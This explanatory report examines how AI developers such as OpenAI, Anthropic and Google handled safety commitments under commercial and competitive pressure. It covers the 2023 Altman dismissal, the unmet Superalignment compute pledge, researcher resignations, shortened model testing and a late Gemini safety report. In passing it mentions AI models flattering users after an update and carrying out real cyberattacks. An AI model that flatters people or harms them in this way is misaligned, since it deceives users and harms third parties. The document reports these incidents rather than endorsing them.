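# How AI developers respond when safety goals are blocked by commercial or competitive pressure

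## The conflict and the ways a developer can respond

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Amazon also train models. These companies set themselves safety goals, which are stated aims or requirements meant to limit harm from a model. Typically, a company promises to finish a test before release, or to stop training if the safeguards are not ready.

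Safety goals take time and money to meet, and customers, investors and rivals give developers reasons to skip them. Between 2020 and the end of 2026, developers repeatedly faced this conflict. Some rewrote the goal, and some quietly missed it. Others held a model back, gave up a contract, or asked governments to impose the same duty on every developer. The responses a company can afford depend a good deal on how it earns its money.

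### How frontier developers earn money

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models by subscription or by the amount a customer uses. OpenAI has the larger consumer business. About 100 million customers pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The company also began selling advertising in ChatGPT this year. Anthropic focuses more on businesses, especially those whose programmers use its coding agent, Claude Code. At the end of September 2026 it had 11,900 customers each paying at least $100,000 a year, up from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo. Google, by contrast, can fund its AI work from search and advertising.

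| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | about $50 billion (end of November 2026) | $81 billion (31 October 2026) |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Commitments to buy computing | about $750 billion by the end of the decade | nearly $900 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from its own disclosures to investors. Most of OpenAI's come from unnamed people who know its finances, and the November figure appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. Annualized revenue, or the "run rate", is a rough measure that scales up sales from a short period, perhaps a month, to a full year. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026) for *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly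 stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so although Anthropic is probably ahead, nobody outside the companies can say exactly by how much.

A new model can change these numbers within weeks. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A later model, GPT-6.2, got a mixed reception, and at the end of November annualized revenue was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. That puts the outlook a little above $60 billion and the shortfall at about $12 billion a year. The people who spoke to the Journal blamed GPT-6.2 for a large part of the shortfall.

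Leads over rivals are short as well, at least in sales. In September, Reuters cited data from the expense platform Ramp in which Astra took about 13% of business spending on AI and Anthropic's Claude Fable took about 8%. In November, The Straits Times still described OpenAI as regaining momentum while Anthropic's growth slowed. Forlini reported that by 4 December OpenAI had stalled and Google's Neon model, released in late November, was taking market share. On this evidence, a well-received model in the autumn of 2026 gave its maker an advantage of less than three months. The lead in capability may be longer or shorter, since customers also respond to price and habit.

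Developers also use their current models to build the next ones, so a delay to one model can delay the next. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares, in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read it as resting on "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The same process also leaves less time for safety work. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is a disclosed risk rather than a forecast, since companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

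### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Most of the safety goals in dispute come from safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on what safeguards different model capabilities call for. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Within a few months, OpenAI adopted a broadly similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind adopted one too.

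The central device is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises that if a model reaches a given capability, specified safeguards will be in place before work continues. The standard example is biological weapons. The developer first describes the capability it worries about, such as giving real help to someone trying to make such a weapon, and then tests each new model for it. If a model has that capability, the developer must have two kinds of protection ready. Misuse filters screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

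The promise is easy to keep until a model comes close to the threshold. From then on, a developer whose filters aren't ready has to hold back a model it could sell.

It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. In a post on the rewritten RSP that it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic says that it has applied the safeguards as a precaution in these cases, as it did in May 2025 with its stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse. A company under more commercial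 pressure could conclude from the same evidence that its model had not crossed the threshold, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

Companies are also mostly free to change their own frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish them, but developers still largely choose the thresholds.

### Commercial pressure, competitive pressure and the collective action problem

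Commercial pressure comes from revenue, users, customers or investors, and pushes a company to release a product or keep it on sale. In late 2026, for example, OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter, had missed its internal sales targets, hoped to list its shares in 2027, and had promised to buy about $750 billion of computing. It would have to pay for that computing even if every rival stopped work. Anthropic faces a similar problem. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it told investors that slow growth could leave it short of cash, because its income rises and falls with use while many of its computing costs are fixed.

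Competitive pressure comes from the fear of falling behind another developer. Anthropic, for example, reportedly believes it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If those rivals stopped, it would no longer have that reason to hurry.

Commercial and competitive pressure usually arrive together. OpenAI, for example, wanted to catch up with Anthropic partly because it wanted a successful listing. But the two pressures call for different remedies. A law that binds all developers can relieve competitive pressure, but it doesn't reduce a loss-making company's need for cash. A company's legal form doesn't resolve the conflict either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose,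 the responsible development of AI. The requirement to balance these doesn't determine which takes priority when a release date is at stake.

Competitive pressure creates a collective action problem. A developer that holds back a model with a dangerous capability loses sales, loses customers to rivals, and starts later on its next model. The benefit to the world depends on what other developers do. If they hold back too, the capability arrives later and there is more time to prepare for it. If they carry on, another company, perhaps a less careful one, releases it at about the same time. So every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but each might still decide that slowing down alone isn't worth it.

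Anthropic has made this argument to the public and to its investors. It warned in the prospectus that other developers might not take comparable precautions, and that its own efforts could then leave some of the danger in place. In its post on the RSP, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards it had once planned for much more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report on the security of model weights that rated protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

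The argument applies to a safety goal only to the extent that the goal's benefit depends on other companies, and developers have an obvious interest in applying it more broadly. Anthropic itself says that it put its stricter biological safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. A chatbot company's protections benefit its own users whatever its rivals do. One company's restraint can also spread, as the quick adoption of frameworks after the first RSP suggests.

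### Seven responses to one situation

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Tuesday. Its safety framework requires it to finish misuse tests first, but the testers need three more weeks. A large customer is waiting for the model, and a rival will launch its own at the end of the month. The developer can respond in seven ways, some of which it can combine.

- *Reframing* is changing what a safety goal says, or who has to meet it. The developer edits its framework so that the tests need only have started before release, or so that the rule applies only when rivals test to the same standard. The model comes out on Tuesday and, on paper, the company has kept its word.
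- A *lapse* leaves the commitment on paper while the developer misses it or meets it late. Nobody touches the framework. The model comes out on Tuesday, and the test results follow a month later or never.
- A *trade-off* gives up part of the release, or part of the safety goal, to keep the rest. The developer could give the model to forty customers whom it has vetted and make everyone else wait for the results. It could also finish the biological-weapons tests and drop the ones for fraud.
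- *Delay* is stopping training or release for a time, with the intention of resuming. The launch moves by three weeks. If the model would have closed a gap as large as OpenAI's in November 2026, those weeks cost about $700 million in sales.
- *Refusal* keeps the safety goal and accepts the loss. The large customer threatens to sign with the rival unless it gets the model on Tuesday. The developer says no, and the customer goes.
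- *Withdrawal* is leaving a contract, a product, a company or the competition for good. The developer cancels the model, or shuts the product line that needed it. Employees can withdraw too: the head of testing might resign over the Tuesday launch.
- *Common rules* are agreements or laws that put the same safety duty on rivals. The developer asks legislators to make every company finish its misuse tests before release, or tries to reach an agreement with the rival directly.

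Reframing and a lapse can both lead to the release of the same half-tested model, but reframing is easier to detect because readers can compare two versions of a framework line by line. Spotting a lapse requires knowing when the tests ended, and often only the company knows that. A rewrite is not proof of bad faith, since some goals were badly written to begin with and developers learn from using them. Timing helps to distinguish bad faith from honest revision. An edit made the week before a launch that would have broken the old rule deserves more suspicion than the same edit made when no launch is near.

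A developer can ask for common rules, but legislation takes months at best, and until it passes the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it. A company can sincerely campaign for a law while doing what the law would forbid, and it can readily explain this by pointing to the collective action problem.

Part of this list dates back to *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman examined what customers and members do when a firm or an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or object from within (voice). Loyalty keeps some people from leaving at once, which gives their objections time to work. The distinction fits employees of AI companies well. A researcher who resigns in protest, for example, draws attention to the problem but loses her say in the next decision. It fits the companies themselves less well, because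 a developer that misses its own deadline has nobody above it to complain to.

### Five questions for comparing cases

Real cases are messier than the Tuesday launch example, and companies describe their own conduct favorably. We can compare cases by asking five questions about each.

1. What was the goal? The wording matters, since a promise to finish tests and a promise to carry out "appropriate" tests bind a company very differently.
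2. What blocked it? The answer may be commercial pressure, competitive pressure or both, and sometimes it is a technical problem that the company would have had anyway.
3. Who bore the cost? A delay costs the company sales, while a lapse moves the risk to users and to the public, who usually have no say. When employees resign, they may give up pay or shares.
4. Who outside the company could check? A published framework, a court record or an outside tester's report counts for more than a statement from the company.
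5. Did it last? A developer can hold firm in March and give way in June, when a rival launches.

The fourth question is often the hardest to answer. OpenAI is still private, and even its revenue becomes public mainly through leaks and investor calls. Anthropic has had to publish regular accounts since it listed its shares in November 2026, so outsiders can see much more of what a delay costs it. But financial accounts do not show whether the misuse tests were complete when a model came out.

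## Leaving OpenAI: a failed dismissal, an unmet computing pledge and new companies, 2020 to 2024

Employees often know that a developer is missing a safety goal long before outsiders can find out. Employees whose managers won't act on their objections can leave, and OpenAI lost several groups of senior people this way between 2020 and 2024. One group founded Anthropic. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave at once, and by doing so overturned a decision by the company's board.

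### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Some of them had built GPT-3, the 2020 language model that showed how much models improve when developers make them larger and train them on more data. Amodei has since said in interviews that the group believed this scaling would keep working but wouldn't make a model safe by itself, so developers had to work on safety from the start.

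In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said he had disagreed with how OpenAI went about commercialization, and that he had worked on the commercial release of GPT-3 himself. He denied that the split was over OpenAI's turn toward selling products or its partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, though many accounts attribute it to one or the other. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and more useful to start a company whose good practices rivals would feel pressure to copy. This is one founder's recollection, and by then he was running OpenAI's main competitor.

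The plan partly worked, as the spread of safety frameworks showed. But Anthropic's founders also gave OpenAI a new competitor, and they couldn't control how fast other companies moved. Anthropic had a first version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and the race started anyway, so Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

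By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue had reached $11.6 billion, against $6.7 billion for OpenAI, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. The article also describes a price war between the two companies. So some of the competitive pressure on OpenAI now comes from people who left because they wanted more attention to safety. They gave up their say in OpenAI's safety policy and gained full control of Anthropic's, but nobody can say whether they would have achieved more by staying.

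### The dismissal of Sam Altman, day by day

OpenAI's founders had tried to make sure that someone could overrule the company's managers. A nonprofit controlled the business. Its directors were bound by its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

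In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. That October Toner had co-written a paper that treated Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude more favorably than OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. She later said that Altman responded by trying to get her off the board. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also raised concerns about how Altman handled safety and commercialization, along with allegations that he had lied to colleagues.

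- *Friday, 17 November.* Four directors, all but Altman and Brockman, dismissed Altman on a video call and told Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, only minutes before the public announcement. In that announcement OpenAI gave the reason that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his chairmanship and was supposed to stay on as president, but he quit within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported. Three senior researchers followed him, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), including Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the risks of AI.
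- *Saturday, 18 November.* Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication.
- *Sunday, 19 November.* Altman returned to the office to negotiate, and the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. According to press reports at the time, the directors also asked Amodei whether he would take over and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.
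- *Monday, 20 November.* Employees published a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Microsoft had assured them that it had a job for everyone. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and said publicly that he regretted his part in it.
- *Tuesday, 21 November.* Late in the evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. He was back as chief executive on Wednesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

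### Whether safety was the cause

OpenAI's board never said that it dismissed Altman for recklessness about safety, though accounts of AI often present the dismissal that way. In its statement that Friday, which IT World Canada's *Altman out at OpenAI; Murati appointed interim CEO* reproduces, the board said only that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission" and named no unsafe product or broken rule. Shear, whom the same directors had just hired, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. A law firm later reviewed the events for the new board and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

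The review is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the New Yorker's 2026 reporting, as relayed by Tech Brew, it produced no written report, so outsiders have only OpenAI's summary of it. Toner gave a different account in May 2024, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's new chairman responded by citing the review's conclusion.

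The two accounts are more compatible than they appear. A part-time board cannot run safety tests itself and depends on what the chief executive tells it. If the directors believed Altman was misleading them, they could no longer oversee safety, even if no particular model alarmed them. Toner's account supports that reading, but she was defending her own decision, and the directors did not make this case when it might have persuaded people.

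### Why the board's authority failed

The directors kept all their legal powers through the weekend and used them to appoint a chief executive twice in three days. But OpenAI's value depended on researchers who could resign and on computing that Microsoft supplied.

Neither the staff nor Microsoft could easily have beaten the board alone. Employees who quit without another job would have lost the computing they needed for their work, and probably a lot of money, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology but would have struggled to train successors without the people who had made it. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone solved both problems. If the directors had still insisted on their decision, they would have kept control of a company with almost no staff.

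The board members seem to have considered that OpenAI might be destroyed. In their letter, the employees complained that the board had told executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That may have been correct, because the nonprofit existed to serve humanity and had no duty to preserve a business. But if OpenAI had closed, the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, under a board that answers to shareholders.

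The board might have changed the result by handling the dismissal better. The directors accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty without giving an example, and they had not prepared Microsoft or the staff. Madry's resignation suggests they hadn't even won over the people at OpenAI who worked on AI risk. A board with a specific, documented complaint might have kept enough employees to survive the week. But it would still have needed those employees, most of whom had a financial interest in OpenAI's growth.

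OpenAI had less oversight after the affair. Altman's allies have since filled the board that had the power to fire him, and insiders say the company's charter no longer guides its behavior, according to the New Yorker's account, as reported in Tech Brew. The threat to leave, Hirschman's "exit", proved powerful at OpenAI, but employees used it against the board, which was supposed to put the mission before profit.

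### The 20% computing pledge

Sutskever remained an employee but was rarely seen after Altman's return. The safety team he led with the researcher Jan Leike was already short of computing power.

OpenAI had announced this team, called Superalignment, in July 2023. Its task was to work out within four years how people could steer and control superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans. This kind of research takes a lot of computing power. For example, to test whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, researchers have to train both and repeat the experiment with many variations. OpenAI therefore promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

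The pledge's wording was open to dispute. "Secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so the pledge would shrink as a share of OpenAI's computing as the company bought more. OpenAI also set no yearly schedule. Spread evenly, the pledge would have given the team 5% of the July 2023 total each year, but OpenAI could also have saved most of it for the last year without breaking the pledge. Outsiders couldn't check how much the team received because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its computing between teams.

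*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the promised resources. According to Quartz's summary of the article, OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, and the team's allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

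Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Comparing that figure with the pledged 20% may overstate the shortfall, because the New Yorker's percentage could be a share of OpenAI's total computing at a later date, when a fifth of the July 2023 amount would have been less than 20%. Even so, the repeated refusals of the team's requests indicate that it wasn't receiving computing on schedule. All of this comes from unnamed sources, but Leike said much the same under his own name.

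### The resignations of May 2024

In mid-May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Leike explained why in a series of posts on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time before reaching a "breaking point" (quoted in BTW Media). In *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, Palazzolo summarizes Leike's complaint that the company had given Superalignment too few resources and too little say over its work. Leike also wrote that safety had taken second place to products.

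OpenAI dissolved the team the same week and folded its work into wider research. The company said this would integrate safety more deeply across its research. Goldman (2024) reported the change alongside Leike's closing message, in which he urged his former colleagues to act with the gravity their work deserved and said he was counting on them.

Altman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had more to do. A day later he and Brockman published a longer reply, arguing that OpenAI had helped raise awareness of the risks and had built up the practices needed to release its models safely. They wrote that it was acceptable to delay releases for safety work, but they did not say how much computing power Superalignment had received. With the team gone, OpenAI no longer had an obvious way to keep the pledge in its original form.

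The resignations brought some changes and drew attention to a lapse that outsiders could not have seen. Around the same time, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, had refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the requirement within days and told former employees that it would not take their shares. It also set up a new safety committee, though Altman initially sat on it.

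Leike had asked for more computing power and more influence for safety research, and he got neither at OpenAI. He joined Anthropic before the end of the month. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August. OpenAI did shift computing power toward safety in 2026, after serious incidents with its own models, but those who had left in 2024 had no say in how it was used.

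### Safe Superintelligence and its plan to sell nothing

Sutskever tried to remove the commercial pressure altogether. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), the company would have one goal and one product and would not rush releases to beat competitors, an approach it called scaling "in peace". SSI said it would release nothing until it had developed superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

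SSI has no customers to lose by delaying, but it still has to pay for computing, so it depends entirely on investors. They valued it at $5 billion in September 2024 and at about six times as much in a $2 billion funding round the following year, when it had roughly 20 employees. In July 2026, Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) still put its value at about $32 billion, although it had shown no product and given no public demonstration in two years.

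That month the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake in SSI. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Neither company disclosed the sum. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, citing The Information, reports that a source put it at several billion dollars, on top of more than $3 billion from earlier investors. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion. If that total includes Nvidia's investment, the investment would be a little under $4 billion.

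More money has brought SSI more interest in a product, and Globes reported that investors were pressing for one. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that the world could see what it does before it becomes very powerful. In early August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the SSI investor Andreessen Horowitz, said he had access to what he called the most important model release of the year. He didn't name the developer, and others guessed it was SSI.

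SSI does not appear to have released a model since then. It has kept to its plan in the literal sense that it has sold nothing, but its founder has already softened the argument for the plan. The change could have a good safety reason, because outsiders learn about a model's dangers by using it. It would also please the investors, and nobody outside SSI can tell which reason matters more.

Leaving OpenAI gave Sutskever the freedom to put safety first, but SSI is secretive, and he has shown the public no evidence of how he has used that freedom. 凤凰网 notes that SSI published no research in its first two years. According to Exame, Nvidia agreed to invest only after getting "rare access" to the company's work, so a large investor could inspect research that the public could not.

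### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after four months, and said he was leaving the industry.

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He accused both of racing toward AI that can improve itself. He found Anthropic's safety work sincere, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*,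 which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Unlike Leike, who had blamed his employer's choices, Coxon blamed competition, which in his view would push even a well-meaning company into compromises.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's posts the next day and agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is a personal guess, but the statement about the plan is stronger evidence because Hubinger is in a position to know whether one exists.

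It is harder to credit Coxon with a change of policy. Later in September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, and KSAT's *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) notes that they did so after he resigned. But Amodei and other Anthropic executives had urged the industry to slow down before Coxon left, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently carried out real cyberattacks, which gave the companies their own strong reason to call for a slowdown. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon himself accepted that leaving would not slow the race and described his exit as one more voice from inside.

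In October, Zvi Mowshowitz described a "preference cascade" in *AI #189*, in which people begin to say openly what they had believed privately because they see others doing it. He listed another resignation and a day of testimony in New York among its signs, and also mentioned that OpenAI had fired three safety employees. He did not link any of these events to Coxon specifically.

By November Coxon doubted his decision to quit. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that in a conversation at Stanford University he said he had been unsure whether he would have more impact "by staying and doing safety research", and that he might go back. He had given up his first Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, but he still held shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money" and declined to give up. Later that month he pledged to donate his equity, according to the contents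 list of Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

Coxon also told the Stanford audience that frontier developers want to go as fast as possible and talk about slowing down only to keep large numbers of staff from leaving. This was his opinion, and Hubinger's reply suggests that at least some people at Anthropic mean what they say. But if Coxon is even partly right, employees have more influence while they can still threaten to leave than after they have gone. One resignation makes little difference to a company with thousands of employees. Staff who object together, as those who signed an open letter in July 2026 did, can still leave later. OpenAI gave way in November 2023 when nearly all its employees threatened to leave, but they were demanding the return of their chief executive.

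## Shorter testing, late safety reports and adjustable requirements at OpenAI and Google, 2024 to 2025

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI the same week it launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. GPT-4o was the first big test of the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI had promised to check its models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI ran the checks but gave the testers one week. Over the following year, OpenAI and Google each released models before publishing safety reports on them, and OpenAI rewrote its framework so that it could lower its requirements if a rival took less care.

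### One week to test GPT-4o

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

A member of the team that ran the tests, who was also anonymous, said the team had prepared for the short schedule. He had realized in April that time would be limited, and he agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group,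 a group of internal advisers, that they would have little time to review the results. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that nobody wanted to repeat it. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan was sensible because it let the testers act on a bad result without asking for a delay. But it could only help with problems they could recognize within a week. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and it did. OpenAI's report, published that August, almost three months after the launch, rated the model below the level at which the framework would have blocked its release. The rush therefore probably did no catastrophic harm, although OpenAI was guessing when it set the date. The framework's tests were not meant to catch everyday problems, such as the flattery that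 an update to GPT-4o introduced in April 2025.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testers' time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the newspaper's finding that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes had less than a week with newer models. One current tester called this "reckless" because more capable models call for more caution. The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change, because OpenAI finished training that model before ChatGPT came out, when no rival was pressing the company. But it is hard to explain a drop from six months to a week by that alone.

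OpenAI answered that it had automated much of the testing. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a partial answer, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and repeat them for every new version. But automated tests only measure what somebody has already thought to measure, while an expert with a few weeks can look for new problems.

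Former employees also complained that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model, and then released a later version. A former member of the technical staff called this bad practice, according to Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, The Decoder reported.

The other complaint was about fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow subject. Testers can fine-tune a copy of a model on biology, for example, to see how much it could help a determined attacker. OpenAI had promised in its 2023 framework to test versions of its models adapted for misuse. But The Decoder noted that for one biological task, the safety report for o3-mini, released in early 2025, gave a fine-tuned result only for the older GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the public deserved to know if the company wasn't following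 through.

Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework lists fine-tuning as a step for when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, which it rarely does. Testers must still use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, so part of the old promise remains. Every model the framework covers now goes through automated tests, followed by slower work by outside experts or in laboratories if the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework.

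When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shorter testing, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to this new framework. OpenAI must have been drafting it well before the story appeared, so the timing proves little. Still, the framework turned some apparent lapses into policy. For example, a tester who complained in May 2025 that nobody had fine-tuned the latest model would have had a weaker case than in March.

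Outsiders have no good way to tell whether testers have more time today. Heidecke has since left, Gizmodo reported. In a memo about the reorganization that preceded Heidecke's departure in July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that release cycles "have come down greatly", according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report*. Faster releases make long tests harder to fit in, though they don't necessarily mean shorter tests.

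### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing safety report

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (also called a system card), the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days it opened the model to all its free users, writing on X that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap", as TIME reported.

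Google had promised more than this, as *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) explains. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the best existing ones. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It agreed to be open about how it carried out its safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, and to explain "how, if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models.

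On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model reached its production launch. Google had just given Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions of people, although a trial with a few thousand users can find faults that testers miss. Calling the release experimental would not have protected anyone if the model had been able to help someone make a weapon.

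Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the card was six pages long and gave few details of the safety evaluations. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". TIME reported that on 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google had found that the model was significantly better in areas such as hacking, but judged that its abilities there were not yet dangerous. The company also mentioned outside testers without naming them.

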